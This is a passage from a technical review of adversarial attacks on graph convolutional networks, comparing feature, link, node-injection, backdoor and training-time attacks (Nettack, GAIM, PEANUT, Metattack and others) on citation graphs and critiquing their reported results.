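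| Distance from target | Layers in the GCN | Cora-ML | CiteSeer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hop | 2 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 hops | 2 | 92% | 100% |
| 3 hops | 2 | 0% | 8% |
| 4 hops | 2 | 0% | 0% |
| 3 hops | 3 | 54% | 87% |
| 4 hops | 3 | 0% | 6% |
| 4 hops | 4 | 17% | 64% |

Against a two-layer network, an attacker could force almost any class on the target by altering almost any node in its receptive field. Against deeper networks, attacks from the edge of the receptive field succeeded less often. This fits the influence formula, since each additional hop usually reduces the graph factor, and an attacker who must keep features between 0 and 1 eventually cannot compensate. CiteSeer gives the attacker more room than Takahashi's Cora-ML because it has 3,703 words to alter rather than 1,433, and because its papers average about 2.8 links rather than 4.0, so intermediate nodes dilute the change less.

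The drop from 92 to 17 per cent on Cora-ML may not be due to distance alone, though. Takahashi's deeper networks also have wider layers, and he did not test nearby attackers against them.

Two of the CiteSeer results contradict the L-hop bound. PoisonProbe succeeded in 8 per cent of cases (16 of 200) at three hops against a two-layer network and in 6 per cent (12 of 200) at four hops against a three-layer network, although a feature change at those distances cannot affect the target. Takahashi does not explain these successes. They all lie exactly one hop beyond the network's reach. An error that overstated some distances by one hop would produce this pattern, for example if Takahashi measured distance on a slightly different version of the graph from the one the network used. The network might instead have assigned some targets to the chosen class before the attack, but then similar successes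 should appear at four hops against a two-layer network, and there are none.

For comparison, Takahashi ran Nettack, the attack of Zügner and colleagues, on the same two-layer networks. With the attacker node one hop from the target, Nettack succeeded in 68 per cent of cases on Cora-ML and 55 per cent on CiteSeer. Takahashi restricted it to a single attacker node, although its indirect mode normally spreads changes over several neighbours. Nettack also makes whole rather than fractional changes, one at a time, and Takahashi stopped it as soon as another change no longer lowered the target's margin. The success criterion favoured Nettack, since any wrong class counted. The comparison shows the advantage of altering many features at once by fractional amounts, but it doesn't show that PoisonProbe is the stronger attack under equal limits.

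### Choosing the attacker node

An attacker with several accounts to choose from would prefer the one that needs the smallest change. Takahashi ranked candidates by a score he called poisoning efficiency. For a node two hops from the target, the score is the sum of 1/(number of links) over all the nodes that connect the two. If the only path from the target t to node v is t–a–v, and a has no other links, v scores 1/2. If a has 98 more neighbours, v scores 1/100. For nodes farther away, the score is the product of these fractions along each shortest path, summed over all such paths.

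The theory mostly supports this score. In a two-layer linearised GCN, the influence of a two-hop node is the same kind of sum, with self-links counted in the degrees, divided by the square root of the product of the target's and attacker's degrees. The target's degree is the same for every candidate, so omitting it doesn't change their ranking, but omitting the attacker's degree makes the score too high for well-connected candidates. The score is also the same for all one-hop neighbours, so Takahashi chose among them at random.

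To test the score, Takahashi attacked 200 targets on each dataset from two-hop nodes with different scores. The best-scored node needed the smallest change for 85 per cent of targets on Cora-ML and 90 per cent on CiteSeer. The mean rank correlation between score and size of change was 0.92 on Cora-ML and 0.96 on CiteSeer. The printed formula for this correlation probably contains a misprint. It lacks the "1 −" of Spearman's coefficient, so it would give 0 for perfect agreement, but Takahashi describes +1 as perfect agreement, and the 85 and 90 per cent results also suggest a close match.

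The choice of node affected the size of the change much more than the success rate:

| Two-hop attacker | Dataset | Success rate | Mean reported size | Mean number of other nodes changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best score | Cora-ML | 99.0% | 4.8 | 12.0 |
| Worst score | Cora-ML | 89.5% | 44.7 | 23.1 |
| Best score | CiteSeer | 100% | 2.7 | 7.1 |
| Worst score | CiteSeer | 97.0% | 48.3 | 12.9 |

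The mean of 44.7 for the worst-scored node on Cora-ML is too large to be a Euclidean distance, which suggests that Takahashi reported squared distances. He also describes one-hop attacks on this graph as reaching complete success at a size of around 50, which suggests the same. The 48.3 on CiteSeer could be either, since 3,703 features allow Euclidean distances of up to 60.9.

Another result suggests that PoisonProbe missed smaller solutions. When Takahashi used it to alter the three best-scored nodes on Cora-ML together instead of one node, the mean size of the change rose from 4.8 to 18.0. For a given target, the smallest successful change with three nodes cannot be larger than with one, because the attacker can leave the other two unaltered. Takahashi drew new random targets for each setting, which may account for part of the increase. On CiteSeer, the mean fell from 2.7 to 1.2, as expected.

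### Side effects on other nodes

The altered features also reach every other node within range of the attacker. Takahashi counted how many of these nodes changed class. On Cora-ML, an attack from a random one-hop neighbour changed the class of 11.3 other nodes on average, with a median of 4. An attack from two hops away changed 22.2 on average, with a median of 13.5, because it needed larger feature changes. Only 2 per cent of the one-hop attacks and none of the two-hop attacks left the class of every other node unchanged. A fraudster who alters one account to get another misclassified may therefore also change the labels of a dozen others, and a sudden cluster of changed labels could reveal the attack.

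Takahashi tried to limit the damage by adding a penalty to the quantity that PoisonProbe minimises:

β Σ_q max(0, max_{i≠c} Z_qi − Z_q,o(q)).

The sum runs over all nodes except the target and the attacker node, and o(q) is the class the network assigned to q before the attack. With β = 0.01, the mean number of changed nodes fell only slightly, from 11.3 to 9.3 at one hop and from 22.2 to 22.1 at two hops.

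He suggested that a better value of β might help, but the formula itself may be the problem. As printed, it omits the attacker's chosen class c from the comparison, so a bystander that switches to c adds nothing to the penalty. Such switches are probably the most common side effect, because the altered features favour class c at every node they reach. Comparing each bystander's original class with all other classes, including c, would correct this.

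### One attacker with a limited number of words

Finkelshtein, Baskin and colleagues (2020), in *Single-Node Attacks for Fooling Graph Neural Networks*, also gave the attacker a single node but limited the number of words it could change. They described their attack as the first of this kind to work through an arbitrary single node, although Takahashi had published a shorter version of his paper in 2019. In their example, a malicious user joins a social network, behaves normally, then publishes one carefully written post. This causes the network's classifier to block an innocent user or fail to block another malicious one. The affected user need not be a direct contact of the attacker.

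On graphs with binary features, the attack computes the gradient of the target's loss with respect to the attacker node's features, flips the word with the largest gradient among those not yet flipped, and repeats. It stops when the target's class changes or when it reaches a limit just below the average number of words per node, which is about 18 flips on Cora and about 31 on CiteSeer. On PubMed and a Twitter graph, where features are not binary, Finkelshtein and colleagues limited both the share of features changed and the size of each change. The attacker needs gradients from the model itself or from a model trained to imitate its outputs.

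Unlike Takahashi, they wanted every change to correspond to a possible edit of the text. Flipping whether a word is present meets this condition, because someone can add or delete the word. But a small change to an averaged word embedding, a list of numbers that summarises the meaning of a text, may not correspond to any text. They therefore expressed the Twitter features in terms of word frequencies before attacking them.

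The table gives accuracy on the test nodes, in per cent, after an attack on each of them:

| Attacker node | Cora | CiteSeer | PubMed | Twitter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 80.5 | 68.5 | 78.5 | 89.1 |
| Random node at least two hops away | 76.5 | 61.2 | 75.5 | 87.8 |
| Random node within reach | 71.5 | 47.7 | 74.3 | 85.5 |
| Node with the largest gradient | 64.4 | 37.5 | 68.5 | 53.9 |
| Neighbour with the fewest links | 61.2 | 34.5 | 66.0 | 55.8 |
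| The target itself | 53.4 | 23.4 | 46.3 | 80.1 |

With a limit on words, distance weakens the attack far more than in Takahashi's experiments. Random attackers two or more hops away lowered accuracy on Cora by 4.0 points, compared with 27.1 for direct attacks.

The choice of neighbour matters just as much. Using the neighbour with the fewest links lowered accuracy by 19.3 points on Cora and 34.0 on CiteSeer, about 71 and 75 per cent of the loss from direct attacks. This choice follows from the influence formula and requires no knowledge of the model. On the three citation graphs, it worked better than choosing the node with the largest gradient, which requires the model or an imitation of it. The gradient method can be a poor guide to the effect of many whole feature flips, because a gradient describes only very small changes and the method picks the node by its single largest gradient entry.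 On PubMed, the best indirect attack caused only 39 per cent of the loss from direct attacks.

On Twitter, attacks through a chosen node did much more damage than direct attacks. This is possible because each layer of a GCN gives a neighbour's features more weight than the target's own if the neighbour has fewer links. For a user with degree 100 and a contact with degree 2, both including the self-link, the weights are 0.01 for the user's own features and 0.07 for the contact's. The Twitter results for attacks through a chosen node varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of about 10 points.

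*Single Node Injection Attack against Graph Neural Networks* (2021) argues that this kind of attack is unrealistic because changing an existing node requires a high level of authority. The objection is strong if the attacker picks the best neighbour in the graph, since he would have to hijack that particular account. It is weaker if he edits his own account, as in the example of the malicious user. But he then can't choose his position freely, so the relevant results are the much smaller losses from random attackers.

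### A few attackers against the whole graph

Other experiments let the attacker control a small set of nodes and measure the total loss of accuracy, instead of attacking one target at a time. The attacker nodes count towards this accuracy, but if they make up 1 per cent of the graph, misclassifying them can lower test accuracy by only about one percentage point on average. Any larger loss must come from indirect effects on other nodes.

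Ma and colleagues let the attacker alter 1 per cent of the nodes, but none of the 10 per cent with the most links. The attacker could see the graph but not the model's weights or predictions, chose nodes one at a time by the greedy random-walk method described earlier, and added the same vector to the features of each. This vector changed 2 per cent of the features by one unit each, or 28 words on Cora.

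In experiments by Ma and colleagues, a greedy method of choosing which nodes to alter lowered the accuracy of a two-layer GCN from 85.6 to 78.5 per cent on Cora, from 75.1 to 65.1 on CiteSeer and from 85.7 to 77.3 on PubMed. Altering randomly chosen nodes did about half as much damage, leaving accuracies of 81.3, 71.3 and 82.0 per cent. On Cora, choosing the permitted nodes with the most links lowered accuracy to 78.2 per cent, slightly more damaging than the greedy method. When the 30 per cent of nodes with the most links were barred, accuracy on Cora fell only to 80.7 per cent, so denying attackers the well-connected nodes reduces the damage but does not prevent it.

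The attack did much more harm to a seven-layer jumping knowledge network, a design by Xu and colleagues that combines the outputs of all layers. In one version, altering 1 per cent of the nodes cut accuracy on Cora from 86.2 to 52.7 per cent. This is a loss of 33.5 points, so each attacker node caused more than 30 others to be misclassified on average. In a deeper network, a typical node influences each target less but reaches many more targets.

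The attack is only partly black-box, because Ma and colleagues used the model's gradients to decide which words to change. They averaged the gradients over all nodes and argued that this coarse information stands in for an attacker's knowledge of the subject. For example, a spammer who has never seen the classifier may still know which words make a message look harmless. The experiments are therefore a fair test of choosing nodes without access to the model, but not of carrying out the whole attack without it.

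Adding one vector everywhere is also inefficient, since the words that move a paper out of one class may do nothing to a paper in another. *GAIM* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2024) chooses the nodes and their words together. It trains a linearised GCN as a surrogate and, for each candidate attacker node, considers every node in its neighbourhood and every wrong class. In the surrogate, each feature affects the gap between two classes independently, so the best change moves a feature to its upper or lower limit, depending on the sign of its weight. The method selects the features with the largest effects, up to the budget, and checks whether changing them is enough to change the neighbour's class.

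The candidate's score is the largest number of neighbours that it can push into the same wrong class. Yang and colleagues require a single class because changes that push towards different classes could cancel when combined. They build the final change for each attacker node from the features that appear most often in the successful changes. Once a neighbour has counted towards one attacker node's score, it no longer counts for the others, so the method avoids choosing several nodes with the same victims.

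Under the same limits as Ma and colleagues (1 per cent of nodes, 2 per cent of features and no access to the top 10 per cent of nodes by degree), GAIM reduced a two-layer GCN's accuracy from 86.3 to 67.6 per cent on Cora, from 74.9 to 57.1 on CiteSeer and from 85.0 to 61.1 on PubMed. In the same tests, Ma and colleagues' method reduced accuracy to 83.1, 65.8 and 82.1 per cent. Their method performed considerably worse on Cora and PubMed than in its original paper, so the comparison exaggerates GAIM's advantage. GAIM still beats the originally published results by 8 to 16 points, although the data splits differ.

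Tailoring the words to each chosen node accounts for much of the gain. When Yang and colleagues gave every chosen node the same change, accuracy on Cora was 77.7 per cent, compared with 67.4 per cent for tailored changes. The higher figure is close to the 78.5 per cent that Ma and colleagues had reported for their shared vector. In a citation graph, a paper's neighbours mostly belong to one class, so one tailored change can work against many of them.

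Yang and colleagues also tested a two-layer jumping knowledge network. Its accuracy on Cora fell from 88.0 to 64.6 per cent, only slightly more than the GCN's did. The much wider gap between the two designs in Ma and colleagues' experiments, where the jumping knowledge network had seven layers, is therefore probably due mostly to the difference in depth.

On a graph of 232,965 Reddit posts, GAIM altered the features of 0.1 per cent of the nodes and reduced the GCN's accuracy from 94.1 to 73.1 per cent. If the test nodes are typical, each altered node caused about 200 others to be misclassified, on average. However, the features in this graph are embeddings with no natural limits, and Yang and colleagues let each feature move to the highest or lowest value found anywhere in the data. They attribute the severe damage to this wide range.

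### Whole-word changes through the target's neighbours

Mafi and colleagues tested indirect attacks on single targets under a much tighter budget of one to five flipped words. Their attack, SepAttack, uses the single-target solution presented with their separation principle. It chooses the flips with the largest effect according to the influence formula. In the indirect mode, it can flip words in any of the target's direct neighbours but not in the target itself.

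They attacked 40 correctly classified papers on each dataset and averaged the results over five runs of a two-layer GCN. The table gives the percentage of targets that each attack misclassified.

| Attack | Dataset | 1 flip | 2 flips | 3 flips | 4 flips | 5 flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SepAttack, direct | Cora | 13.0 | 17.5 | 20.0 | 22.0 | 23.0 |
| SepAttack, through neighbours | Cora | 9.5 | 13.0 | 16.0 | 18.5 | 19.0 |
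| Nettack, direct | Cora | 8.0 | 15.0 | 17.5 | 18.5 | 19.5 |
| Nettack, through neighbours | Cora | 6.0 | 10.0 | 12.0 | 16.0 | 16.5 |
| SepAttack, direct | CiteSeer | 8.5 | 11.0 | 14.0 | 17.5 | 19.5 |
| SepAttack, through neighbours | CiteSeer | 7.5 | 9.0 | 11.5 | 13.0 | 15.5 |
| Nettack, direct | CiteSeer | 5.5 | 8.0 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 10.5 |
| Nettack, through neighbours | CiteSeer | 5.0 | 7.5 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 10.0 |

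With five flips, SepAttack succeeded about four fifths as often through neighbours as it did directly. Finkelshtein and colleagues similarly found that a well-chosen neighbour gives the attacker most of the power of a direct attack on these two graphs. The result also agrees with the influence formula, in which a neighbour with few links has almost as much weight as the target itself. About half of the indirect successes needed only one flip, so those targets were already close to the boundary between two classes.

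SepAttack's lead over Nettack is less informative. In the linearised GCN the effects of separate flips add up, so scoring each flip exactly and taking the best ones gives the best combination. Both attacks do this, and they would choose the same flips if they had the same weights and permitted words. But Mafi and colleagues class SepAttack as white-box and Nettack as grey-box. SepAttack uses the weights of the network under attack, while Nettack uses its surrogate and, in its original form, can add only certain words. These differences probably explain most of the lead.

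The samples are also small. Five runs of 40 targets make 200 attempts, so the success rates of 19.0 and 16.5 per cent on Cora correspond to 38 and 33 successes. SepAttack's clearest practical advantage is that it takes about 6 milliseconds per target on Cora, compared with about 400 for Nettack.

### Why success rates of 99 and 19 per cent are both correct

Takahashi's best-scored attacker succeeded in 99 per cent of cases on the graph he calls Cora-ML, while SepAttack succeeded through neighbours in 19 per cent on what appears to be the same graph. Takahashi's task was harder in two respects, because his attacker was two hops away and had to produce a particular wrong class. The difference must therefore come from what the attackers could do to the features.

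One reason is that Takahashi set no budget. In the earlier example where the target's neighbour has 98 extra links, an attacker two hops away needs 81 flips. Mafi and colleagues would record a failure after five flips, whereas Takahashi's PoisonProbe can continue through all 1,433 words.

But the missing budget is only part of the explanation. Takahashi also reports success rates for changes smaller than 1.0, the Euclidean length of a single flip. This threshold is the same whether or not he squared the distances. With changes below this threshold on Cora-ML, random one-hop attackers succeeded in more than 90 per cent of cases, and the best-scored two-hop attackers in about 65 per cent. SepAttack succeeded in 9.5 per cent of cases with one flip through neighbours.

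Fractional changes can produce a gap of this kind. Suppose 700 absent words all favour the wrong class equally. Raising each by 0.038 gives a change with a Euclidean length of 1.0, but the increases add up to about 26 whole words and, in the linearised GCN, affect the target as much as 26 flips. The attacker who needed 81 flips, a change of length 9, could succeed with a fractional change of length 3.1. The advantage is smaller with real words because they differ in weight, but it remains large whenever many words each carry a little evidence about the class.

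The scale of the features may widen the gap. Kipf and Welling divided each paper's features by their sum before training. Takahashi based his networks on Kipf's published code but did not say whether he kept this step. If he did, each word in an average Cora paper had a value of about 0.055, and a change of length 1.0 was several times as long as the paper's feature vector.

Finkelshtein and colleagues' results fall between the two extremes. Assuming their attacks corrected none of the existing errors, flipping up to about 18 words at the neighbour with the fewest links changed 24 per cent of the correct predictions on Cora. On CiteSeer, up to about 31 flips changed 50 per cent. These rates and SepAttack's apply best to an attacker who can only add or delete words in a document. Takahashi's rates apply more closely where features are continuous measurements that an attacker can shift slightly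 all at once.

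## Experiments that change edges, add nodes or corrupt the training graph

Attacks on links tend to need fewer changes than attacks on features, because a new link brings all the words of another paper into the target's neighbourhood, while changing a word affects only one feature. In tests on their linear surrogate, Zügner and colleagues lowered a target's margin more by changing links than by changing words. A direct attacker who could change both needed about three changes to cause a misclassification. Indirect attackers were much less successful, mainly because they could not add links to the target.

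### How Nettack chooses its changes

Nettack, the attack by Zügner and colleagues, searches for an altered graph that maximises the target's log-probability for some wrong class minus that for its current class. This is a two-level problem because the retrained network's weights depend on the graph the attacker chooses. Nettack therefore scores its changes on the linear surrogate, using fixed weights W from the clean graph.

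At each step, the attack lists every permitted word flip, link addition and link removal at the attacker nodes. It computes the target's scores after each change, makes the most damaging one, and repeats this on the altered graph until it has used up its budget.

For a word flip, the influence formula gives the new scores exactly. A changed link is harder to score because it alters Â. However, the product XW stays the same, and the target's scores are a sum of its rows weighted by the target's row of Â². Nettack therefore only has to update that row. Its entries are

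[Â²]_tv = (ã_tv/d̃_t + a_tv/d̃_v + Σ_k a_tk a_kv/d̃_k) / √(d̃_t d̃_v).

Here a_tv is 1 if t and v are linked and 0 otherwise, and ã_tv is the same except that it is also 1 when t and v are the same node. The sum covers the walks from t to v through a common neighbour k. If the attacker adds or removes the link between nodes m and n, only their degrees and a few terms that involve them change. Nettack subtracts the old terms and adds the new ones, which takes the same small number of operations however large the graph is. On the path t–a–v, for example, a new link at a raises a's degree, counting its self-link, from 3 to 4, and the entry for v falls from 1/6 to 1/8.

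This exact scoring matters because, as Zügner and colleagues found, a gradient sometimes has the wrong sign for the effect of adding or removing a whole link. On a graph of political blogs, a direct attack that followed gradients left 41 per cent of targets correctly classified, compared with 6 per cent for Nettack.

The greedy search can still miss good combinations of links because links, unlike word flips, interact through node degrees. Two links that look weak separately may work well together.

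### The tests for plausible changes

Nettack rejects changes that would make the graph look suspicious. To check changes to links, it assumes that node degrees follow a power law, in which the share of nodes with degree d is proportional to d^(−α). It fits one exponent α to the original graph, one to the altered graph and one to both together. The test statistic is twice the gain in log-likelihood from using the two separate exponents instead of the shared one. Nettack accepts a change only if this statistic stays below 0.004, while a conventional test at the 5 per cent level would allow values up to 3.84. Of pairs of independent samples from the same power law, 95 per cent would fail Nettack's test.

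For words, the test uses co-occurrence. Each word in a paper has a weight of one divided by the number of other words it occurs with anywhere in the data. A new word passes if the words it has occurred with before carry more than half of the paper's total weight. Suppose a paper has three words that occur with 10, 20 and 1,000 others, giving them weights of 0.1, 0.05 and 0.001. A new word passes if it has occurred with the first, but fails if it has occurred only with the other two. Occurring with very common words therefore counts for little. The attacker may always delete words.

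Neither test compares the two papers that a new link connects, so a citation between papers with no words in common can pass as long as the overall degree distribution barely changes.

### Attacks through five neighbours

Zügner and colleagues ran their main experiments on five random splits of the data, with their usual budget of the target's degree plus two. In the indirect mode, they used five random nodes from the target's neighbourhood as attacker nodes. The table gives the percentage of targets that a GCN classified correctly after retraining on the altered graph. PolBlogs is a graph of political blogs with 1,222 nodes, 16,714 links and two classes.

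| Attack | Cora-ML | CiteSeer | PolBlogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 88 | 93 |
| Nettack on the target itself | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Nettack through five neighbours | 67 | 62 | 86 |
| Random links from the target to nodes of other classes | 61 | 60 | 36 |

The indirect attack lowered accuracy by 23 points on Cora-ML, 26 on CiteSeer and 7 on PolBlogs, compared with 86 to 89 points for the direct attack. Random links attached to the target did more damage than the optimised indirect attack on all three graphs, so in these experiments access to the target's own links mattered more than carefully choosing changes elsewhere.

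The small loss on PolBlogs fits the influence formula. The average blog has 27 links, so five neighbours usually supply only a small part of what reaches the target. A direct attacker benefits from high degree because the budget grows with it. For a blog with 27 links, the attacker may add 29 new ones, outnumbering the originals.

The choice of attacker nodes leaves some doubt about how indirect the attack was. Nettack's formal rule allows changes to the link between an attacker node and the target. If the attacker node is a direct neighbour, that link already exists and can only be removed. But the average paper in this version of CiteSeer has 3.6 links, and Zügner and colleagues do not explain how they chose five neighbours for targets with fewer than five. If they also used nodes two hops away, the rule would have allowed the attack to link those nodes directly to the target.

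The indirect attack worked even when the GCN's weights were fixed rather than retrained. This was expected because the attacker nodes were inside the target's receptive field, so these results do not show that an attacker can affect targets outside it.

Zügner and colleagues tested how much of the graph an attacker needs to know by giving Nettack only the part of Cora-ML closest to the target, then applying its changes to the full graph. Direct attacks were still effective with 10 per cent of the graph, while indirect attacks needed about 75 per cent and had to make more changes.

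The same indirect changes affected other models. The accuracy of a column network, another message-passing design, fell from 84 to 68 per cent on Cora-ML, from 76 to 54 on CiteSeer and from 92 to 62 on PolBlogs. The accuracy of DeepWalk, which learns representations from random walks and ignores the words, fell from 82 to 59 per cent on Cora-ML and from 71 to 48 on CiteSeer. But on PolBlogs it rose from 63 to 91 per cent, which suggests that the figure from before the attack is unreliable.

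### Why new links favour a direct attacker

When SepAttack flipped five words on Cora, direct attacks succeeded only four percentage points more often than attacks through neighbours. An example in the linearised GCN shows why changing links works differently from flipping words.

Suppose there are two classes of paper, every paper has four links, the graph has no cycles, and every paper's words favour its own class by the same amount. The target and all the papers near it share a class. The attacker adds links to papers of the other class, which are surrounded by papers of that class. The indirect attacker spreads the links as evenly as possible over the target's four neighbours. The table gives the target's margin as a fraction of its original value.

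| Links added | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the target | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.17 | −0.08 |
| At its neighbours | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.62 |

The budget of degree plus two allows six links. Using all six at the target causes a misclassification, but using them at its neighbours leaves 62 per cent of the margin intact.

The first direct link, added at the target itself, lowers the margin by 0.28, while the first indirect link, added at one of the target's neighbours, lowers it by only 0.07. The effects differ because a two-layer network only uses papers within two hops of the target. A direct link puts the other paper u one hop away and u's own neighbours two hops away, so the words in all of them affect the prediction. With an indirect link, u is two hops away and its neighbours are too far away to contribute.

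Links at the same neighbour also weaken each other, because what passes through the neighbour is divided by its degree, which rises with every link. In this example, the other class's papers cannot reach a total weight above 0.18 in the target's scores, however many new links are added at one neighbour. The combined weight of new links at the target has no such limit and grows roughly as the square root of their number.

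Word flips leave all these weights unchanged, so each flip keeps its full effect as more are added. A neighbour's weight can also be close to the target's own. If one of the four neighbours is linked only to the target, a word flip at that neighbour has 85 per cent of the effect of the same flip at the target. A new link at that neighbour has only 60 per cent of the effect of a new link at the target, and a second new link there has less than half the effect of the first.

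The published success rates probably exaggerate the contrast, though. Flipping five words is a weak attack that mostly changes the predictions for targets already close to the class boundary, and both direct and indirect attackers can do that. Nettack's larger budget lets a direct attacker change the prediction for nearly any target, so the indirect attacker's weakness shows on the more secure targets.

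### Fake nodes and their links

In Jin and colleagues' terms, an injection attack is direct if a new node links to the target, so a strictly indirect one would have to keep every new node at least two hops from the target.

Wang, Eaton, Hsieh and Wu proposed an early attack with fake nodes in 2018. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2022) write in *Neighboring Backdoor Attacks on Graph Convolutional Network* that the method extended Nettack's greedy search to generate the fake nodes' features step by step. They criticise this search as slow and its results as suboptimal.

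NIPA, which Sun, Wang and colleagues published in 2020, adds its nodes before training. According to *PEANUT*, it uses deep reinforcement learning to choose the new nodes' links and labels one after another. Reinforcement learning suits this task because the combined effect of the choices only becomes clear once the network has trained on the altered graph. The labels give NIPA a second way to affect existing nodes, since a labelled fake node enters the training loss and can shift the weights for the whole graph. But NIPA can also affect the nodes it links to directly through those links alone, so a loss of accuracy under NIPA is not by itself evidence of an indirect effect.

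### PEANUT

The attack in *PEANUT* adds nodes to the graph of an already trained network. It needs one query that returns the network's output scores for every node, but no gradients or surrogate model. The new nodes do harm by connecting existing nodes to each other, and by default they have no features.

In a two-layer linear network, a two-step walk can lead from one real node to a new node and on to another real node. Let B be the table of link weights between real and new nodes. If the attacker adds these weights to the normalised graph, the scores of the real nodes change by

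B Bᵀ X W.

The attack maximises the size of this change for a fixed sum of squared weights in B. The optimal solution gives every new node the same pattern of links, up to a scale factor. The pattern is the dominant eigenvector of H Hᵀ, where H = XW holds the scores that each node's features would produce on their own. The attacker cannot observe H, so it uses the output scores Z instead. The resulting vector has one entry for each real node, and the entries are largest for nodes whose scores are strong in a direction that many nodes share. A simple filter could remove negative links, so the attack chooses the sign that makes most entries positive and sets the remaining negative ones to zero.

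The formula also shows that the attack is direct, because a real node with no link to any new node has a zero row in B and its scores do not change. In practice the network normalises the graph after the attack, which spreads small effects further, but the main damage occurs at nodes linked to the new ones. The misleading words reach these nodes from other real nodes, which are now two hops away through a new node.

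The table gives the fall in accuracy, in percentage points, for a two-layer linear GCN. Without an attack, the GCN's accuracy was 86.9 per cent on Cora, 73.4 on CiteSeer and 83.0 on PubMed. "Random" means new nodes with random link weights under the same budget.

| New nodes, as a share of the original nodes | Cora, aligned | Cora, random | CiteSeer, aligned | CiteSeer, random | PubMed, aligned | PubMed, random |
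|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 6.3 | 7.9 |
| 5% | 41.6 | 33.3 | 8.9 | 6.4 | 35.5 | 29.4 |
| 10% | 58.7 | 56.4 | 30.3 | 23.9 | 42.1 | 38.5 |

Aligning the weights with the eigenvector added 2 to 8 points at the two larger budgets but was slightly worse than using random weights at the smallest. Most of the damage must therefore come from the large number of weak links that both versions use.

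The budget allows many such links because it limits the sum of their squared weights. On Cora, the budget for 27 new nodes is about 132, enough for 132 ordinary links. An attacker who spreads it evenly over all 2,708 papers can instead give each of the 73,116 possible links a weight of 0.04. Together these weights equal about 3,100 ordinary links, more than half the number in the original graph. With 135 new nodes, a paper's total link weight to fake nodes can reach 5.7, while the average paper has about four real links. This may explain why the damage jumps when the share of new nodes rises from 1 to 5 per cent. Takahashi's attacker gained the same advantage from fractional changes to features.

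A citation or friendship cannot normally have a weight of 0.04. *PEANUT* argues that common software accepts weighted links without checking them, and that some applications, such as traffic forecasting, expect them. Its discrete variant replaces the weights with a limited number of whole links, and the paper leaves improving such variants to future work. The results in the table are therefore a poor guide to what fake accounts with ordinary links could do.

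In a more extreme test, the attacker added weights after the software had normalised the graph. Accuracy on Cora fell by 59 points with two new nodes, and larger budgets caused exactly the same drop. This attack requires access to an internal input of the network, which someone who only opens new accounts does not have.

### Neighbouring backdoors

A backdoor makes a model behave normally until its input contains a particular trigger. Attackers usually plant one by training the model on altered examples, but Chen and colleagues' neighbouring backdoor leaves the training data and the weights unchanged. Its trigger is a single new node that the attacker links to a target after training, so it is an evasion attack and, by default, a direct one.

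The trigger's words depend only on the weights and the class that the attacker wants. In the linearised GCN, the method ranks each word i for class c by

Σ_j (W_ic − W_ij),

where j runs over all classes, and gives the trigger the q words with the highest values. As the influence formula implies, this ranking does not depend on the trigger's position. The same node can thus serve against every target, and the attacker needs no knowledge of the graph to design it.

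On Cora, a 50-word trigger moved 65 to 97 per cent of the test nodes to the chosen class, depending on the class, and a 100-word trigger moved 87 to 99 per cent. An average Cora paper has only about 18 words, so triggers this large would stand out. On PubMed, a single-feature trigger moved 73 to 89 per cent of nodes. PubMed's usual features are weighted word frequencies rather than zeros and ones, so setting one of them to 1 may be a much larger change than adding one word to a text.

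Chen and colleagues also varied which nodes the trigger was linked to. For six of Cora's classes, it succeeded on 46 to 60 per cent of nodes when linked to the target alone, and on 66 to 87 per cent when also linked to the target's neighbours. They conclude that a trigger could also work without a direct link to the target, but they give no results for a trigger linked only to the neighbours.

The theory supports their conclusion for some targets. Suppose a target has four neighbours with no other links. In the linearised GCN, a trigger linked only to those neighbours has a weight of 0.27 in the target's scores, compared with 0.19 for a trigger linked only to the target. But the indirect trigger needs four links instead of one, and it is weaker when the neighbours have many links. If each neighbour has four links before the trigger is added, including the one to the target, the indirect trigger's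 weight is 0.13 and the direct trigger's is still 0.19.

### Metattack and the route through training

Nettack's changes are selected using fixed model weights, without accounting for the effects of retraining. Zügner and Günnemann (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning*, designed an attack that accounts for these effects. Their method, now known as Metattack, is designed to lower accuracy over the whole graph rather than on a single target.

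Metattack computes how the attacker's loss after training would respond to a change in each link. It uses the same linear surrogate as Nettack and trains it for T steps of gradient descent. In the simplest version, each step changes the weights θ by

θ_(s+1) = θ_s − η ∂ℓ/∂θ_s,

where ℓ is the training loss and η is the step size. Because ℓ depends on the adjacency matrix A, so do the weights after every step. The derivative of the attacker's loss Q with respect to the links is therefore

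dQ/dA = ∂Q/∂A + (∂Q/∂θ_T)(dθ_T/dA).

The first term of the meta-gradient is the effect of a link on predictions when the weights stay fixed. The second is the link's effect through the weights, which the method finds by applying the chain rule backwards through all T training steps. The experiments used T = 100.

The attacker wants errors on unlabelled nodes but does not know their true classes. The strongest version of Metattack therefore trains the surrogate on the clean graph, treats its predictions as the true labels and looks for changes that make the retrained model disagree with them. If Q measures these errors, a positive entry of the meta-gradient favours adding a link and a negative entry favours removing one. Metattack makes the single best permitted change, retrains the surrogate from new random weights and repeats. It applies Nettack's test on degrees and never removes a node's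 last link.

The table gives the percentage of unlabelled nodes that a GCN misclassified after training on a graph with 5 per cent of its links changed. The fixed-weight method ignores the second term of the meta-gradient. The random method removes links within classes and adds links between classes, using the true labels of all nodes.

| Method | Cora-ML | CiteSeer | PolBlogs |
|---|---|---|---|
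| No attack | 16.6 | 28.5 | 6.4 |
| Fixed-weight gradient | 17.2 | 28.3 | 7.8 |
| Random changes using all true labels | 18.0 | 28.9 | 11.2 |
| Metattack | 24.5 | 34.6 | 22.5 |

The fixed-weight method had almost no effect on the two citation graphs, so Metattack's advantage there comes from predicting how its changes will affect training. Most of Metattack's changes resemble the random method's. On Cora-ML, 71 per cent were new links between different classes. But the random method did much less damage even though it had access to all the true labels, so Zügner and Günnemann concluded that linking different classes cannot by itself explain Metattack's strength.

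Zügner and Günnemann also separated the effect of the altered graph from that of the weights learned from it. They changed 25 per cent of the links in Cora-ML, trained one model on the clean graph and another on the altered one, and tested each model on both graphs. The table gives the accuracy in per cent.

| Graph used for testing | Weights from the clean graph | Weights from the altered graph |
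|---|---|---|
| Clean | 85 | 52 |
| Altered | 83 | 40 |

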